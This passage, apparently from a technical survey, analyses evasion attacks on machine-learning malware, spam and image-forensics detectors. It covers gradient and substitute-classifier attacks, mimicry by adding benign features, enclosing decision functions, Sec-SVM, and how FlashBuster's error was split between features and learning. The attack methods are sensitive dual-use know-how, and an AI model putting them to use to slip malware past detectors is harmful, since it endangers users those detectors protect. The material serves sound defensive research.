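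Han and Rubinstein counted an attack as successful if the classifier's output changed within 30 steps. With γ = 0.01, plain gradient descent turned every handwritten 3 into a 4. With γ = 0.125, it succeeded on only 14.8% of them. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.5% in both cases. They concluded that choosing γ carefully makes the classifier robust to gradient descent without reducing accuracy.

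Han and Rubinstein's second attack shows that this robustness may offer little protection. The classifier computes a score for each of the ten digits and picks the highest. Plain descent lowers the current digit's score, f₁, but it may also lower the runner-up's score, f₂, and leave the order unchanged. The second attack instead lowers the quotient f₁/f₂, which it can also do by raising f₂. Against classifiers with γ = 0.5, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%, with changes of about the same average size.

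On a second set of digits, the new direction reached only 71.2%, compared with 38.2% for plain descent. It fell short because f₂ was always negative there, so raising f₁ could lower the quotient. The method also can't test the result for 3s and 4s, because with two classes one score is the negative of the other. Changing the route can help, though. Few digits could be turned into a 0 directly, but Han and Rubinstein doubled the success rate by turning them into a 6 first.

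Gradient descent can also fail when the decision function is too bumpy, because it stops in the first small dip it reaches. An attacker can get around this by attacking a smoother substitute and submitting the result to the real classifier. Biggio and Roli describe how attackers used this method to break distillation, a defence for neural networks that hides the gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that simpler substitutes, with more stable gradients, generally produced evasions that worked better on other classifiers.

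Failed attacks also distort how the formula divides error between the algorithm and the features. The formula takes the attack as given, so if the search gets stuck, the measured rise in error is too small and both vulnerabilities can appear close to zero. A defender should at least repeat the attack with a density term, from other starting points and through a smoother substitute classifier before taking a low miss rate as evidence that the classifier is sound.

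### Starting from a legitimate sample

In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020, first published in 2016), Zhang, Chan and colleagues dealt with flat regions without a density term. They ran the search twice, once from the malicious sample and once from the nearest sample that the classifier labels legitimate. The second search begins where the score is already negative, so a plateau on the malicious side cannot trap it at the start.

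Their attack also has a different goal. It looks for the smallest change that evades detection:

minimise d(x, x⁰) subject to g(x) < 0.

The algorithm runs two searches, one from the malicious sample and one from the legitimate side. Each search steps down the slope of g while the current point counts as malicious, then back towards the original malicious sample once the point counts as legitimate. The algorithm keeps whichever end point is closer to the original. In one two-dimensional example, only the search from the legitimate side found an evasion.

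Demontis and colleagues kept the 2013 goal of the lowest possible score, but used two starting points for nonlinear classifiers. The second was a randomly chosen sample of the opposite class, which they projected onto the region the attacker's constraints allow. For file A, whose scripts cannot be removed, projecting the legitimate document with a = 1 and b = 5 gives a = 3 and b = 5, the same point the density term led to.

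However, the search then moves away from the legitimate sample, because the detector's score still falls with every extra /PageLayout keyword. It continues until b = 20 and ends in the same distant blind spot as before. Unlike a density term, which acts at every step, the starting point has no influence once the search has left it. Starting from a legitimate sample therefore works well against flat gradients but does not reliably make an attack end in mimicry.

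### Points close to the boundary

The attack of Zhang and colleagues stops as soon as it has crossed the boundary by the shortest route it can find. For a linear function g(x) = w·x + c, where w lists the weights of the features, the nearest boundary point has an exact formula,

x′ = x − g(x) w/‖w‖²,

and the attacker needs to go only slightly further. Szegedy and colleagues used the same goal in 2014, in the work that made adversarial examples in deep networks widely known. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what the networks had learned and expected to see substantial changes to the pictured objects. They found changes that people could barely see.

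Such a point may fit neither of the usual descriptions. If the boundary runs through a narrow gap between the classes, the altered sample is not in a blind spot, because training data from both classes is nearby. It may not be mimicry either, because it can still differ from every legitimate sample.

The detector with two keywords can produce this case too. Suppose the learning algorithm had produced g(x) = a − b + 0.5, which also labels every training file correctly. A malicious file with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 0.5. Adding one /PageLayout keyword raises b to 2 and lowers the score to −0.5, so the detector accepts the file. The file is now one keyword away from both known malware and legitimate documents with b = 3, but no training file has the same counts.

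The formula for the two vulnerabilities still covers this file, although the file fits neither of the usual pictures, a distant blind spot or a perfect imitation. If real legitimate documents never have these counts, a better decision function would reject the file, and the error is learning vulnerability. If such documents are more common than malware with the same counts, the best classifier accepts the file, and the error comes from the features. The training data cannot show which case applies because they contain no file with b = 2.

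Shifting the threshold slightly, back to g(x) = a − b + 1, would catch the file without misclassifying any training sample. But if the attacker adds one more keyword, the file has a = 1 and b = 3, the same counts as a legitimate document, and the evasion becomes mimicry.

Small-change attacks can miss this kind of weakness because they stop too early. Melis and colleagues argue that raising the budget step by step, and seeking the most confident error at each level, can reveal faults in the features that minimal changes miss. Confident errors also suit an attacker with a substitute classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that a sample that barely evades the substitute may only rarely evade the real classifier, and for their security tests they returned to seeking the lowest score within a budget.

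### Attacks that stay close to real data

Newer attacks replace the kernel density estimate with learned models of the data. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, attack classifiers of tables that mix numbers with categories. They observe that standard gradient attacks limit only the size of a change, so they often produce records that stand out from real ones. On Adult, a common test dataset, records altered by the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack, visibly left the region of the original data.

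Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on real records. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a record. Training arranges the codes so that a slightly changed code should still decode into a plausible record. The attacker changes the code instead of the record, looking for a small change δ that makes the classifier mislabel the decoded record. To find it, the attacker minimizes the squared length of δ plus a penalty that falls to zero once some wrong class outscores the true one by a chosen margin.

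To measure the result, He and colleagues introduced the In-Distribution Success Rate, the share of attack samples that remain statistically indistinguishable from the input data. Across six datasets and three types of classifier, their method produced far fewer outliers than attacks that change the features directly. The method depends heavily on how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs records, partly because a poor reconstruction makes the decoded record differ from the original even when δ = 0. It also needs enough training data.

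A high rate on this measure makes blind spots an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the attacks work by mimicry. The 2013 density term uses only legitimate files, while He and colleagues compare their samples with the data as a whole. A malicious record could therefore stay typical of malware, cross a badly placed boundary and still count as in-distribution. Recognising mimicry would also require comparing the final sample with the legitimate class alone.

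The method also does not restrict changes to additions. The decoder produces a complete new record and may lower the value of any feature, including the count of scripts that the malware needs.

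## How do decision functions that enclose legitimate data resist evasion?

An attacker gains most from a classifier that accepts far more of the feature space than legitimate files occupy. If each keyword count can run from 0 to 100, the two-count detector g(x) = a − b + 1 accepts 4,950 of the 10,201 possible vectors. The legitimate training files had a equal to 0 or 1 and b between 3 and 8, a range of only 12 vectors. A decision function that encloses the legitimate data rejects most of the other vectors that this detector accepts.

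### A half-space and a closed region

A linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + c, has a flat boundary and gives every point on one side of it (a half-space) the same label, however far away the point lies. If any weight in w is negative, the attacker can lower the score by raising the corresponding feature until the budget runs out or the feature reaches a cap. The other features can stay as they are, so the malicious file keeps everything it needs to work.

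To evade an enclosing function, an attacker has to bring all the features into the accepted region at once. The rectangle around the 12 legitimate vectors rejects any file with even one count out of range, so it rejects file A, but file B can still evade it by mimicry. Enclosure can therefore reduce the learning vulnerability but not the feature vulnerability.

Ordinary training gives a learning algorithm no reason to prefer the rectangle, because the label of an empty region has no effect on the expected error. Biggio and colleagues supplied a reason in their 2015 paper by assuming that malicious samples may appear anywhere in feature space with some non-zero probability. One way to write this is to spread a small extra share ε of malware over the whole space with density u(x). The best classifier then accepts x only where

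p(x, −1) > p(x, +1) + ε u(x).

In an empty region the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so the label is malicious. Where legitimate files are common, a small ε has almost no effect. The boundary falls where legitimate files become about as rare as the assumed stray malware, and a larger ε tightens it around the legitimate files. The defender can make this assumption without guessing which attack will come, whereas adversarial training covers only the attacks the defender generates.

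### The sign of one constant

A support vector machine with a radial kernel can draw closed boundaries, but they do not always enclose the legitimate class. Its score g(x) is a weighted sum of similarities to the training samples, plus a learned bias b (from here on, b is this bias, not a keyword count). Far from all training samples, the similarities approach zero and g(x) approaches b. Russu concludes that if b is positive, the classifier labels distant points malicious and its boundary encloses the legitimate class, whereas if b is negative, it labels them legitimate and the boundary encloses the malware.

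A one-dimensional example needs only one legitimate sample at 0 and one malicious sample at 3:

g(x) = −exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 3)²) + b.

| Bias b | Region labelled legitimate | Score at x = −10 | Label at x = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −1.27 < x < 1.20 | +0.2 | malicious |
| 0 | x < 1.5 | just below 0 | legitimate |
| −0.2 | x < 1.80 or x > 4.27 | −0.2 | legitimate |

All three versions classify both training samples correctly, so training accuracy does not distinguish them. With b = 0, the classifier behaves like a linear one and accepts a whole half-line. With b = −0.2, it accepts everything except a short interval around the malware.

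An attacker starts at x = 3.1 and follows the slope downhill. The slope does not depend on b, so in every version the path leads right, away from both samples. With b = −0.2, the score crosses zero at 4.27, after a move of only 1.17, and the attack succeeds in a blind spot. With b = +0.2, the score falls towards 0.2 and never becomes negative.

The attacker could still have evaded the enclosing version by moving 1.90 to the left. The search failed because it went in the wrong direction and ended on a plateau. Adding a density term or starting from a legitimate sample would have corrected this, so testing an enclosing classifier with plain gradient descent will tend to overstate its security.

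The boundary fits more tightly as b increases. On the left, where the malicious sample has almost no influence, the edge lies at −√(ln(1/b)), which is −0.83 for b = 0.5 and −2.15 for b = 0.01. When b exceeds about 1, the classifier accepts nothing.

The detection threshold matters for the same reason. Raising it from 0 to t is equivalent to replacing b with b − t. If a defender finds b = +0.2 too strict and raises the threshold to 0.3, the effective bias becomes −0.1 and the classifier accepts every distant point. Russu notes that designers may adjust b after training to reach a desired false positive rate. Whether a classifier encloses the legitimate data therefore depends on the threshold in use as well as the trained function.

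To make a kernel classifier enclose the legitimate class better, Russu also tried either penalising training errors differently in the two classes or using a different γ for each class. The test used 5,000 training files and 5,000 test files from a collection of PDF malware, with a Laplacian kernel, which sums the absolute differences between features instead of their squares. Both variants detected more of the altered malware than the standard classifier, and unequal penalties worked better than unequal values of γ.

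### One and a half classes

A one-class classifier is designed to enclose the legitimate data. The most common version in this research, a one-class support vector machine with a radial kernel, adds up a sample's similarity to stored legitimate samples and flags the sample if the total is too low. A sample far from all the stored ones resembles none of them, so the classifier always flags it.

The price is that such a classifier learns nothing from known malware. It has no way to tell that an extra script matters more than an unusual page layout, because both are merely departures from the ordinary. Biggio and colleagues therefore combined it with an ordinary classifier in what they called a one-and-a-half-class system. Three classifiers receive the same feature vector:

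- a two-class classifier, trained on legitimate and malicious samples
- a one-class classifier, trained on legitimate samples only
- a one-class classifier, trained on malicious samples only.

Their three scores form a short vector z(x), which goes to a fourth classifier, the combiner. This is another one-class support vector machine, and it learns only from the scores of legitimate samples. Written so that legitimate samples score low, its decision function is

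g(x) = b − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖²), with every αᵢ positive.

A sample passes only if its three scores together resemble those of legitimate samples. An altered file in a distant blind spot may get an excellent score from the two-class classifier but a poor one from the classifier trained on legitimate files, a combination that is unusual for legitimate samples.

Biggio and colleagues tested the system on spam and on PDF malware. The spam test used the first 5,000 emails of the public TREC 2007 collection. Each email was represented by 500 features, which recorded the presence or absence of 500 words selected from a vocabulary of more than 20,000. The two-class component was linear, as in many real spam filters. The attacker could add words typical of legitimate mail or remove suspicious ones by misspelling them. The PDF test used 2,000 files, 114 keyword counts, and a two-class component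 with a radial kernel, and the attacker could only add keywords.

Both tests used half the data for training and averaged the results over five random splits. Performance is the detection rate averaged over all thresholds that keep the false positive rate below 1%.

The attackers in these tests knew the defence. Attackers with full knowledge had the trained parameters of all four classifiers and could compute the gradient of the combined score through each component. Attackers with limited knowledge trained a substitute for the whole system on a fifth as much data, or 500 emails in the spam test.

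| Classifier | Spam, no attack | Spam, under attack | PDF, no attack | PDF, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class | very high | falls sharply | highest | falls sharply |
| One-class | very low | low | better than on spam | above two-class once the attacker adds enough keywords |
| One-and-a-half-class | about equal to two-class | falls more slowly | slightly below two-class | clearly the best |

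The ranking was the same for both kinds of attacker. On PDF files, the combined system's detection rate fell especially slowly, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the addition-only constraint. Their explanation fits the geometry, because an attacker who can only add content has fewer ways into a closed region than one who can also remove it.

The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain because the attack can stall where the combiner's slope is almost zero. The slope contains the same exponentials as the combiner's score, so this happens for any sample whose three scores are far from those of legitimate samples, as on the plateau in the one-dimensional example. Biggio and colleagues left out the density term that had moved the 2013 attack out of flat regions, and instead ran the search from several starting points and kept the best result. This should help, but the detection rates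 were measured against only one search method, and a better one might lower them.

### The design in other fields

Russu built a smaller version around a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees. A one-class support vector machine checked for unusual samples, and a one-class combiner received both outputs. The data were 17,826 PDF files with JavaScript and 6,776 Flash files, each described by 100 features based on the functions its code calls. Without an attack, the system performed about as well as the best forest.

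Russu then added the function calls of benign files to each malicious one, using up to 50 benign files for JavaScript and up to 6 for Flash. The forest alone lost much of its detection rate, especially on Flash, while the combined system remained far more secure. Russu calls this a mimicry attack, but the one-class component could still separate the altered samples from the benign ones. The altered samples kept all their malicious calls and gained those of several benign files, so they may not have resembled any single benign file. By the definitions used here, most of them were blind-spot evasions. Russu did not design the attack against the combined system, and simulated it on the feature values without building working malware.

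Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) ran a stronger test in image forensics, the detection of tampering in photographs. In *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, they rebuilt the four-classifier system to tell untouched photographs, which take the place of legitimate files, from manipulated ones. The manipulations were resizing, median filtering (which smooths away small details) and contrast enhancement. The system uses 686 features that describe how neighbouring pixels differ, and the experiments used 7,997 photographs.

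For each manipulation, the researchers attacked 100 images. When they designed the attack against the two-class component alone, it always evaded that component but never the complete system. This result somewhat overstates the defence's strength, because the attack stopped as soon as it crossed the two-class boundary, and samples that barely evade one classifier often fail against another.

Once the attacker had full knowledge of the complete system, every attack succeeded. But the attacker had to change the images more, as measured by the mean squared error between the original and attacked images.

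| Manipulation | Distortion, attack on the two-class part | Distortion, attack on the full system | Successful attacks on the full system that the one-class classifier for untouched images also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1% |
| Median filtering | 0.22 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.27 | 0.43 | 23% |

The distortion rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. This made evasion harder but did not prevent it, since the attack had no fixed budget and could alter any pixel.

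The last column shows that, in the resizing test, the component trained on untouched images still rejected 99 of the 100 images that got past the complete system, so by its standard those 99 still did not match untouched images. Barni and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded mainly because it pushed the two-class score so far. The combiner encloses the scores of legitimate samples, not their feature values, and it can accept a poor one-class score if the three scores together stay close enough to the usual ones. The system therefore enclosed legitimate data more loosely than its design suggests, and much of the remaining error may have been learning vulnerability.

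*Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) applies the design to network traffic, using neural networks. One of its two datasets contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, some of it produced by botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. The two-class component is a convolutional network, and autoencoders replace the one-class classifiers. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct samples of one class, and it reconstructs other samples poorly.

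On the botnet data, an iterative gradient attack succeeded 99% of the time against the two-class network and 0% of the time against the complete system. These figures cannot be compared directly with the much worse ones for photographs, because the attackers differed. The paper's threat model assumes an attacker with full knowledge, but its experimental section describes the attacks on the complete system as black-box. The 0% rate therefore does not show how often an attacker who could see the defence and adapt to it would succeed.

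The final stage also differs in a way that affects enclosure. Nowroozi and colleagues feed 2,752 internal values from the three networks into an ordinary neural network trained on both classes. The autoencoders supply information about what is unusual, but the training does not force the last network to use it or to reject unfamiliar combinations of values, so that network may have blind spots of its own.

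### What a tight boundary costs

Legitimate samples can also lie outside the usual region. In network intrusion detection, anomaly detectors learn a profile of normal traffic and flag whatever departs from it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* points out that some harmless traffic is unusual too, so even accurate anomaly detectors often have high false alarm rates.

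The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose a defender draws a box around the legitimate data so that each feature, taken alone, excludes one legitimate file in a thousand. If the features are independent, a box in 100 dimensions rejects 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of legitimate files. With 500 features, as in the spam test, it rejects 39%. Keeping total rejections at 0.5% with 100 features requires each feature to exclude only about one file in 20,000. Estimating such a rare event takes far more legitimate files than most of these experiments had.

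Loosening the box instead leaves a great deal of empty space inside it. Even a box that fits each feature closely admits every combination of values, including combinations that no legitimate file has ever had. Real features depend on one another, and a kernel classifier can follow these dependencies better than a box can. But it must also estimate from a limited sample where legitimate files become rare, and when there are many features, most of the legitimate range contains no training files. A boundary drawn tightly around the training files rejects new legitimate files, while one that also encloses the gaps between them leaves regions where malicious files can go undetected. The one-class classifiers performed very poorly on spam even without an attack, which shows how hard this compromise is with 500 features.

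Choosing the settings is difficult too, because the amount of malware a boundary would admit cannot be estimated from legitimate samples alone. Barni and colleagues used manipulated images to select the settings of their one-class classifiers, but not to train them. They weighted a missed manipulation four times as heavily as a false alarm for the first-stage classifiers and nine times as heavily for the combiner, so the tightness of the boundaries partly reflected their priorities.

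Enclosing the legitimate data keeps attackers out of unfamiliar regions, but it also makes the classifier reject legitimate files that move there over time. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a software update moves ordinary files from 0 to −1.5. With b = +0.2, their score is now about +0.09, and the classifier rejects them all. The versions that accept distant points on that side still accept them.

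Barni and colleagues measured a similar effect when they trained classifiers on uncompressed photographs and tested them on compressed ones. Compression is routine and not malicious, but it changes the relations between pixels. At a JPEG quality setting of 85, the accuracy of resizing detection was 71% for the one-class classifier trained on untouched images, 90% for the two-class classifier and 88% for the complete system, so the two-class component made up for most of the one-class classifier's weakness. With slight random noise instead of compression, the complete system did better than the two-class classifier, at 83% against 74% for the strongest noise tested. A classifier with an open boundary, such as the two-class one, therefore does not always do better on unfamiliar data.

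Retraining on recent legitimate samples lets the enclosure follow such changes, but an attacker can exploit the updates. Russu describes an attack on a face recognition system that stores the average of n images of a user and updates it with each new image that falls within a distance d of that average. The attacker repeatedly presents a face at the edge of this region, on the side nearest the attacker's face. Each accepted image moves the average by d/n. After enough images, the region contains the attacker's face, and the system rejects the real user.

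This is poisoning rather than evasion, but a defender who keeps an enclosure up to date has to guard against it. Russu's countermeasure compares the current average with earlier ones and restores an earlier one if the average has moved too far in a few updates. In the example shown, it stopped the attack after four steps. An attacker could respond with smaller steps, but would need many more attempts.

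### When the attacker designs for the detector

A detector of unusual samples gives an adaptive attacker one more condition to meet. If s(x) measures how unusual a sample is and the detector rejects anything above a limit τ, the attacker searches for

the lowest g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and s(x) ≤ τ.

The density term in the 2013 attack already worked in a similar way. A kernel density estimate can help a defender flag samples far from legitimate data, but an attacker can use the same estimate to work out which way to move a sample to avoid the flag.

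Detectors of this kind have a poor record in image recognition. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published methods for detecting altered images, including one based on kernel density estimates. They defeated all ten with new attack objectives that accounted for the detector. Most of the methods had looked strong against attacks aimed only at the classifier, as the forensic system did when the attack was aimed only at its two-class part. The rejection rule that Melis and colleagues built for their robot's classifier also has to withstand attacks designed to evade the rule itself.

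Enclosure may still help against malware. An attacker on an image classifier can usually change any pixel a little in either direction, so the added requirement of landing inside the legitimate region rarely rules out every solution. An attacker on a PDF detector may be unable to remove the one object that keeps the file outside that region. The forensic attacker, who could change every pixel, succeeded every time, while the attacker who could only add keywords made slower progress. The geometry suggests that this constraint explains the difference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Attack success rates on images are therefore a poor predictor of success rates on malware, and vice versa.

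In a fair test, the attacker should optimise against the classifier and the anomaly detector together, start from legitimate samples as well as malicious ones, and respect the constraints on real files. The 2015 tests on PDF files come closest to meeting these conditions among the experiments on one-and-a-half-class systems.

### Spreading the weight instead

A defender can also make evasion harder without enclosing the legitimate data. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) does this for Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin examines an app without running it and records which permissions, function calls, network addresses and similar items it contains. Each item is a feature with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine because it has to be light enough to run on a phone, and the researchers wanted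 to keep it that light.

When features are 0 or 1, changing K of them can lower the score of a linear classifier by at most the sum of the K largest weights, ignoring their signs:

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ |w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K · max|wⱼ|.

An attacker can therefore evade a classifier that relies on a few heavily weighted features by making a few changes. The secure version, Sec-SVM, adds a constraint to the usual training problem that keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. This forces the classifier to spread its decision over many features. To choose the limits, the researchers simulated attacks on validation data and sought to balance detection under attack with detection in the absence of attacks.

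The experiments used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, training on 30,000 of them at a time and keeping the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. All detection rates are averages over ten runs at a false positive rate of 1%. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the best classifier tested. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the standard classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level after fifteen.

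Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although the two figures give a factor of 7.5. The largest weight was about 2.5 on average in the standard classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. An app with a score of 5 therefore needs at least two changes to reach zero in the standard classifier and at least ten in Sec-SVM. Each change to a real app also risks breaking it, and removing a function call is especially delicate, so an attack that needs fifteen correct changes may fail in practice.

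Sec-SVM still accepts everything on one side of a hyperplane as legitimate. Some of its weights are negative, so an attacker with a large enough budget can keep adding benign features until the score falls below zero, which is impossible in classifiers whose score cannot fall when content is added. Sec-SVM reduces how far each change moves a sample towards the boundary, but it does not confine the accepted region to the area around legitimate data, as enclosure does. Spreading the weight over thousands of features also takes more memory and computation than using a few dozen.

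In another simulated attack, mimicry, the attacker knows the features but not the classifier. The attacker compares how often each feature occurs in malicious and benign apps, and first changes the features that differ most. This attack evaded detection more slowly than the one with full knowledge. But after many changes, the altered malware had almost the same distribution of features as benign apps, even though the attacker had left the original app's permissions and other declared properties in place.

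Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning algorithm can separate such samples satisfactorily, and that the fault then lies in the feature representation. Enclosing the legitimate data would not help either, because the altered apps would already be inside the enclosed region.

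## Can the division be measured in a real detector?

Maiorca and colleagues tried to calculate how much error occurs because altered malware resembles legitimate files, which is harder than seeing the resemblance. They studied FlashBuster, the Flash detector whose failed retraining had led them to divide the error in two. They published the study as a preprint in 2017 and then in a journal in 2020 with new data and experiments. In both versions they blame the features. The 2017 measurements support that conclusion, but the 2020 measurements mostly point to the learning algorithm.

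### What FlashBuster counts

A Flash file consists mainly of tags, which tell the player what to display and how to respond to the user. Some tags contain programs in a language called ActionScript. FlashBuster reads the file without running it. Fourteen of its features count types of tag, such as frames, shapes, sounds and buttons, and the other 4,724 count uses of classes and methods built into ActionScript.

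Malicious Flash files tend to have little multimedia content, often just a rectangle or a blank background, so the tags give some indication of whether a file is malicious. The script counts also help because an attack usually needs built-in functions to manipulate memory. In the 2020 tests, FlashBuster caught more than 90% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Hidost, an earlier detector that uses only file structure, caught 10 to 20 percentage points less.

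The attacker in both versions can add content but not remove it, and FlashBuster caps the counts at 10. The attacks work on feature vectors, so Maiorca and colleagues also checked that real files could be changed to match. They inserted the names of built-in functions after a return statement, where the player never reaches them. The altered files that they ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing malware, behaved as before. A parser that ignores unreachable code would defeat this trick, but an attacker could then hide the names in a branch that looks reachable and never runs.

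### From overlap to error

Because nobody knows the distributions needed to calculate feature vulnerability exactly, Maiorca and colleagues used a measure of overlap, the Bhattacharyya coefficient. If p_b(x) is the share of benign files with feature vector x, and p_m(x) the share of malicious files with that vector, then

BC = Σₓ √(p_b(x) p_m(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous features. BC is 0 if the two classes have no feature vectors in common and 1 if their distributions are identical.

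The link to the Bayes error is short. The smaller of two positive numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. So if the two classes are equally common,

Bayes error = ½ Σₓ min{p_b(x), p_m(x)} ≤ ½ BC.

Maiorca and colleagues calculated this upper bound before and after the attack and called the difference the mimicry parameter:

m = ½ BC_att − ½ BC,

where BC_att compares benign files with the altered malware. They read a positive m as an approximate measure of feature vulnerability.

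With dozens of features, a few thousand files are far too few to estimate the share at every vector. The usual way round this is to assume that each class forms a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud described by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. BC then has a closed form, exp(−D_B), with

D_B = ⅛ (μ_b − μ_m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_b − μ_m) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ_b det Σ_m)],

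where Σ is the average of the two covariances. The first term grows as the centres of the clouds move apart, and the second as their shapes become less alike.

The 2017 calculation went further and gave both clouds the same variance σ² in every direction. The second term then disappears, leaving

BC = exp(−‖μ_b − μ_m‖² / 8σ²).

Under this assumption BC depends only on σ and the distance between the average benign file and the average malicious one.

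### The 2017 measurements

The preprint used 6,635 files, 2,209 of them malicious. Maiorca and colleagues kept only the 50 features whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign files. They trained a linear support vector machine, an RBF-kernel support vector machine and a random forest on half of the files, tested them on the other half, and repeated this for five random splits.

After 100 additions, the attack evaded every support vector machine at a false positive rate of 5%, while the random forest still detected 40% of the altered malware. But a random forest has no gradient to follow, so the researchers altered the malware to evade the RBF support vector machine and then tested it on the forest. They warn that the forest may have done better only because the RBF machine was a poor substitute for it.

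They then retrained the RBF machine and the forest. They took 1,000 malicious training files, altered each with 50, 100 and 150 additions, and added the resulting 3,000 samples to the training set. This made the classifiers only slightly more robust. The mimicry parameter for attacks on the RBF machine rose with the number of additions, and rose again after retraining:

| Additions | m, original classifier | m, retrained classifier |
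|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

Maiorca and colleagues concluded that the attack samples were converging on the benign files and that retraining could not reduce this part of the error.

Another result in the preprint fits this explanation poorly. Retraining on 3,000 attack samples barely changed how well the classifiers handled ordinary files. If those samples had been indistinguishable from benign files, a classifier that learned to reject them would have rejected benign files too. The researchers' own explanation was that the attack samples still differed considerably from the benign training data. That description fits blind-spot evasion better than mimicry.

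### The 2020 measurements

For the journal version, Maiorca and colleagues used 5,828 files, 1,593 of them malicious, and more than 4,000 features. They added a fourth classifier, a support vector machine with a Laplacian kernel, and tightened the false positive rate to 1%.

Retraining was also more thorough. In each round, the researchers picked 500 malicious training files at random, set a limit of between 1 and 100 additions for each, used them to attack the current classifier, and retrained it with the resulting files included. They stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the classifier had stabilized, so it was trained on at most 5,000 attack samples.

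Before retraining, 100 additions were again enough to evade every support vector machine, while the forest detected 20% of the altered malware. Retraining made the linear and RBF machines essentially no more robust, but it clearly improved the Laplacian machine and the forest. Maiorca and colleagues suggest that these two learn boundaries better suited to attacks that change only a few features. All four classifiers used the same features, so a weakness in the features alone cannot explain why retraining helped only two of them.

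The overlap measurement covers only the Laplacian machine, at 50 additions, on one test set. The researchers reduced each feature vector to two numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. The overlap (BC) between benign files and malware was 0.05 before any attack. It fell to 0.01 after the attack on the original classifier and was 0.04 after the attack on the retrained one.

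Maiorca and colleagues call the fall surprising because it means the attacks worked even though the classes may have overlapped less. They conclude that both attacks put the malware in blind spots without imitating benign files.

### The same conclusion from opposite results

The journal version does not give values of m, but they follow from BC. For the original classifier, m is ½(0.01 − 0.05) = −0.02.

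| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 50 | more than 4,000 |
| Attack samples used in retraining | 3,000 in one round | up to 5,000 in up to ten rounds |
| Classifiers clearly helped by retraining | none | two of four |
| Classifier used to measure overlap | RBF machine | Laplacian machine |
| Overlap measured on | the 50 features | a two-dimensional projection |
| m at 50 additions, original classifier | 0.045 | −0.02 |
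| m at 50 additions, retrained classifier | 0.081 | −0.005 |

Too many things changed between the versions to identify a single clear cause of the reversal, but the number of features probably contributed. With 50 features, each capped at 10, a file can hold at most 500 counted items, so an attacker who adds 50 uses a tenth of the maximum. With more than 4,000 features, the same 50 additions use little more than a thousandth of the maximum. They may be enough to move a file into an empty region but far too few to make it match another file.

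The versions do agree on the effect of retraining. Attacks on a retrained classifier ended closer to the benign files than attacks on the original, whether m started at 0.045 or −0.02. This is expected if retraining closes some blind spots and leaves the attacker less room outside the benign region. It also means some of the damage counted as feature vulnerability after retraining was not there before.

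Given the 2020 measurements, the argument that the vulnerability comes from the features must rely on there being no feature that is both typical of malware and impossible to remove. Maiorca and colleagues infer from this that an attacker could in principle build malware that matches benign files exactly, just by adding content.

The lack of a single telltale feature is not enough to support the inference. Mimicry by addition works only if some benign file has at least as much of every feature as the malicious file. Suppose half of all benign files call function A, the other half call function B, and malware always calls both. Neither function is unique to malware, yet a malicious file that cannot drop either call will never match a benign file.

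The "in principle" argument also sets no limit on the number of additions, while the 2020 measurement is for a budget of 50. Maiorca and colleagues expect an attacker who adds more features to imitate benign files better. The argument and the measurement could therefore both be right, with vulnerability coming from the algorithm at small budgets and from the features at large ones. In that case, a better decision function would help first, and new features would matter once attackers had adapted to it.

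### How far the mimicry parameter can be trusted

Even with exact values of BC, m can be far from the true feature vulnerability, because a difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference between the errors. In the earlier example with three cells, the first attack moved 20% of the malware in among the legitimate files and raised the Bayes error from 0 to 0.10, so the true feature vulnerability was 0.10. BC rose from 0 to √0.2, or about 0.45, so m was about 0.22, more than double the true value.

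The bound is loose even when the data suit it perfectly. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure* (Berisha, Wisler and colleagues, 2014) tested it on Gaussian data with known parameters. Where the true Bayes error was 10%, ½BC was 22.04%, and where the true error was 1.90%, it was 4.74%. Replacing the square root with other exponents gives a family of bounds, called Chernoff bounds, which *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) describes as generally not very tight.

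The mimicry parameter m may also have the wrong sign, which matters more than overestimating a rise. Suppose that 20% of benign files and 20% of malware share one cell, and the rest of each class has a cell to itself. BC is 0.20 and the Bayes error is 0.10. An attacker then moves half of the shared malware into the main benign cell and the other half into empty space. The Bayes error falls to 0.05, because only 10% of the malware now shares a cell with benign files. BC rises to √(0.8 × 0.1), or 0.28, and m is +0.04, even though the attack made the classes easier to separate.

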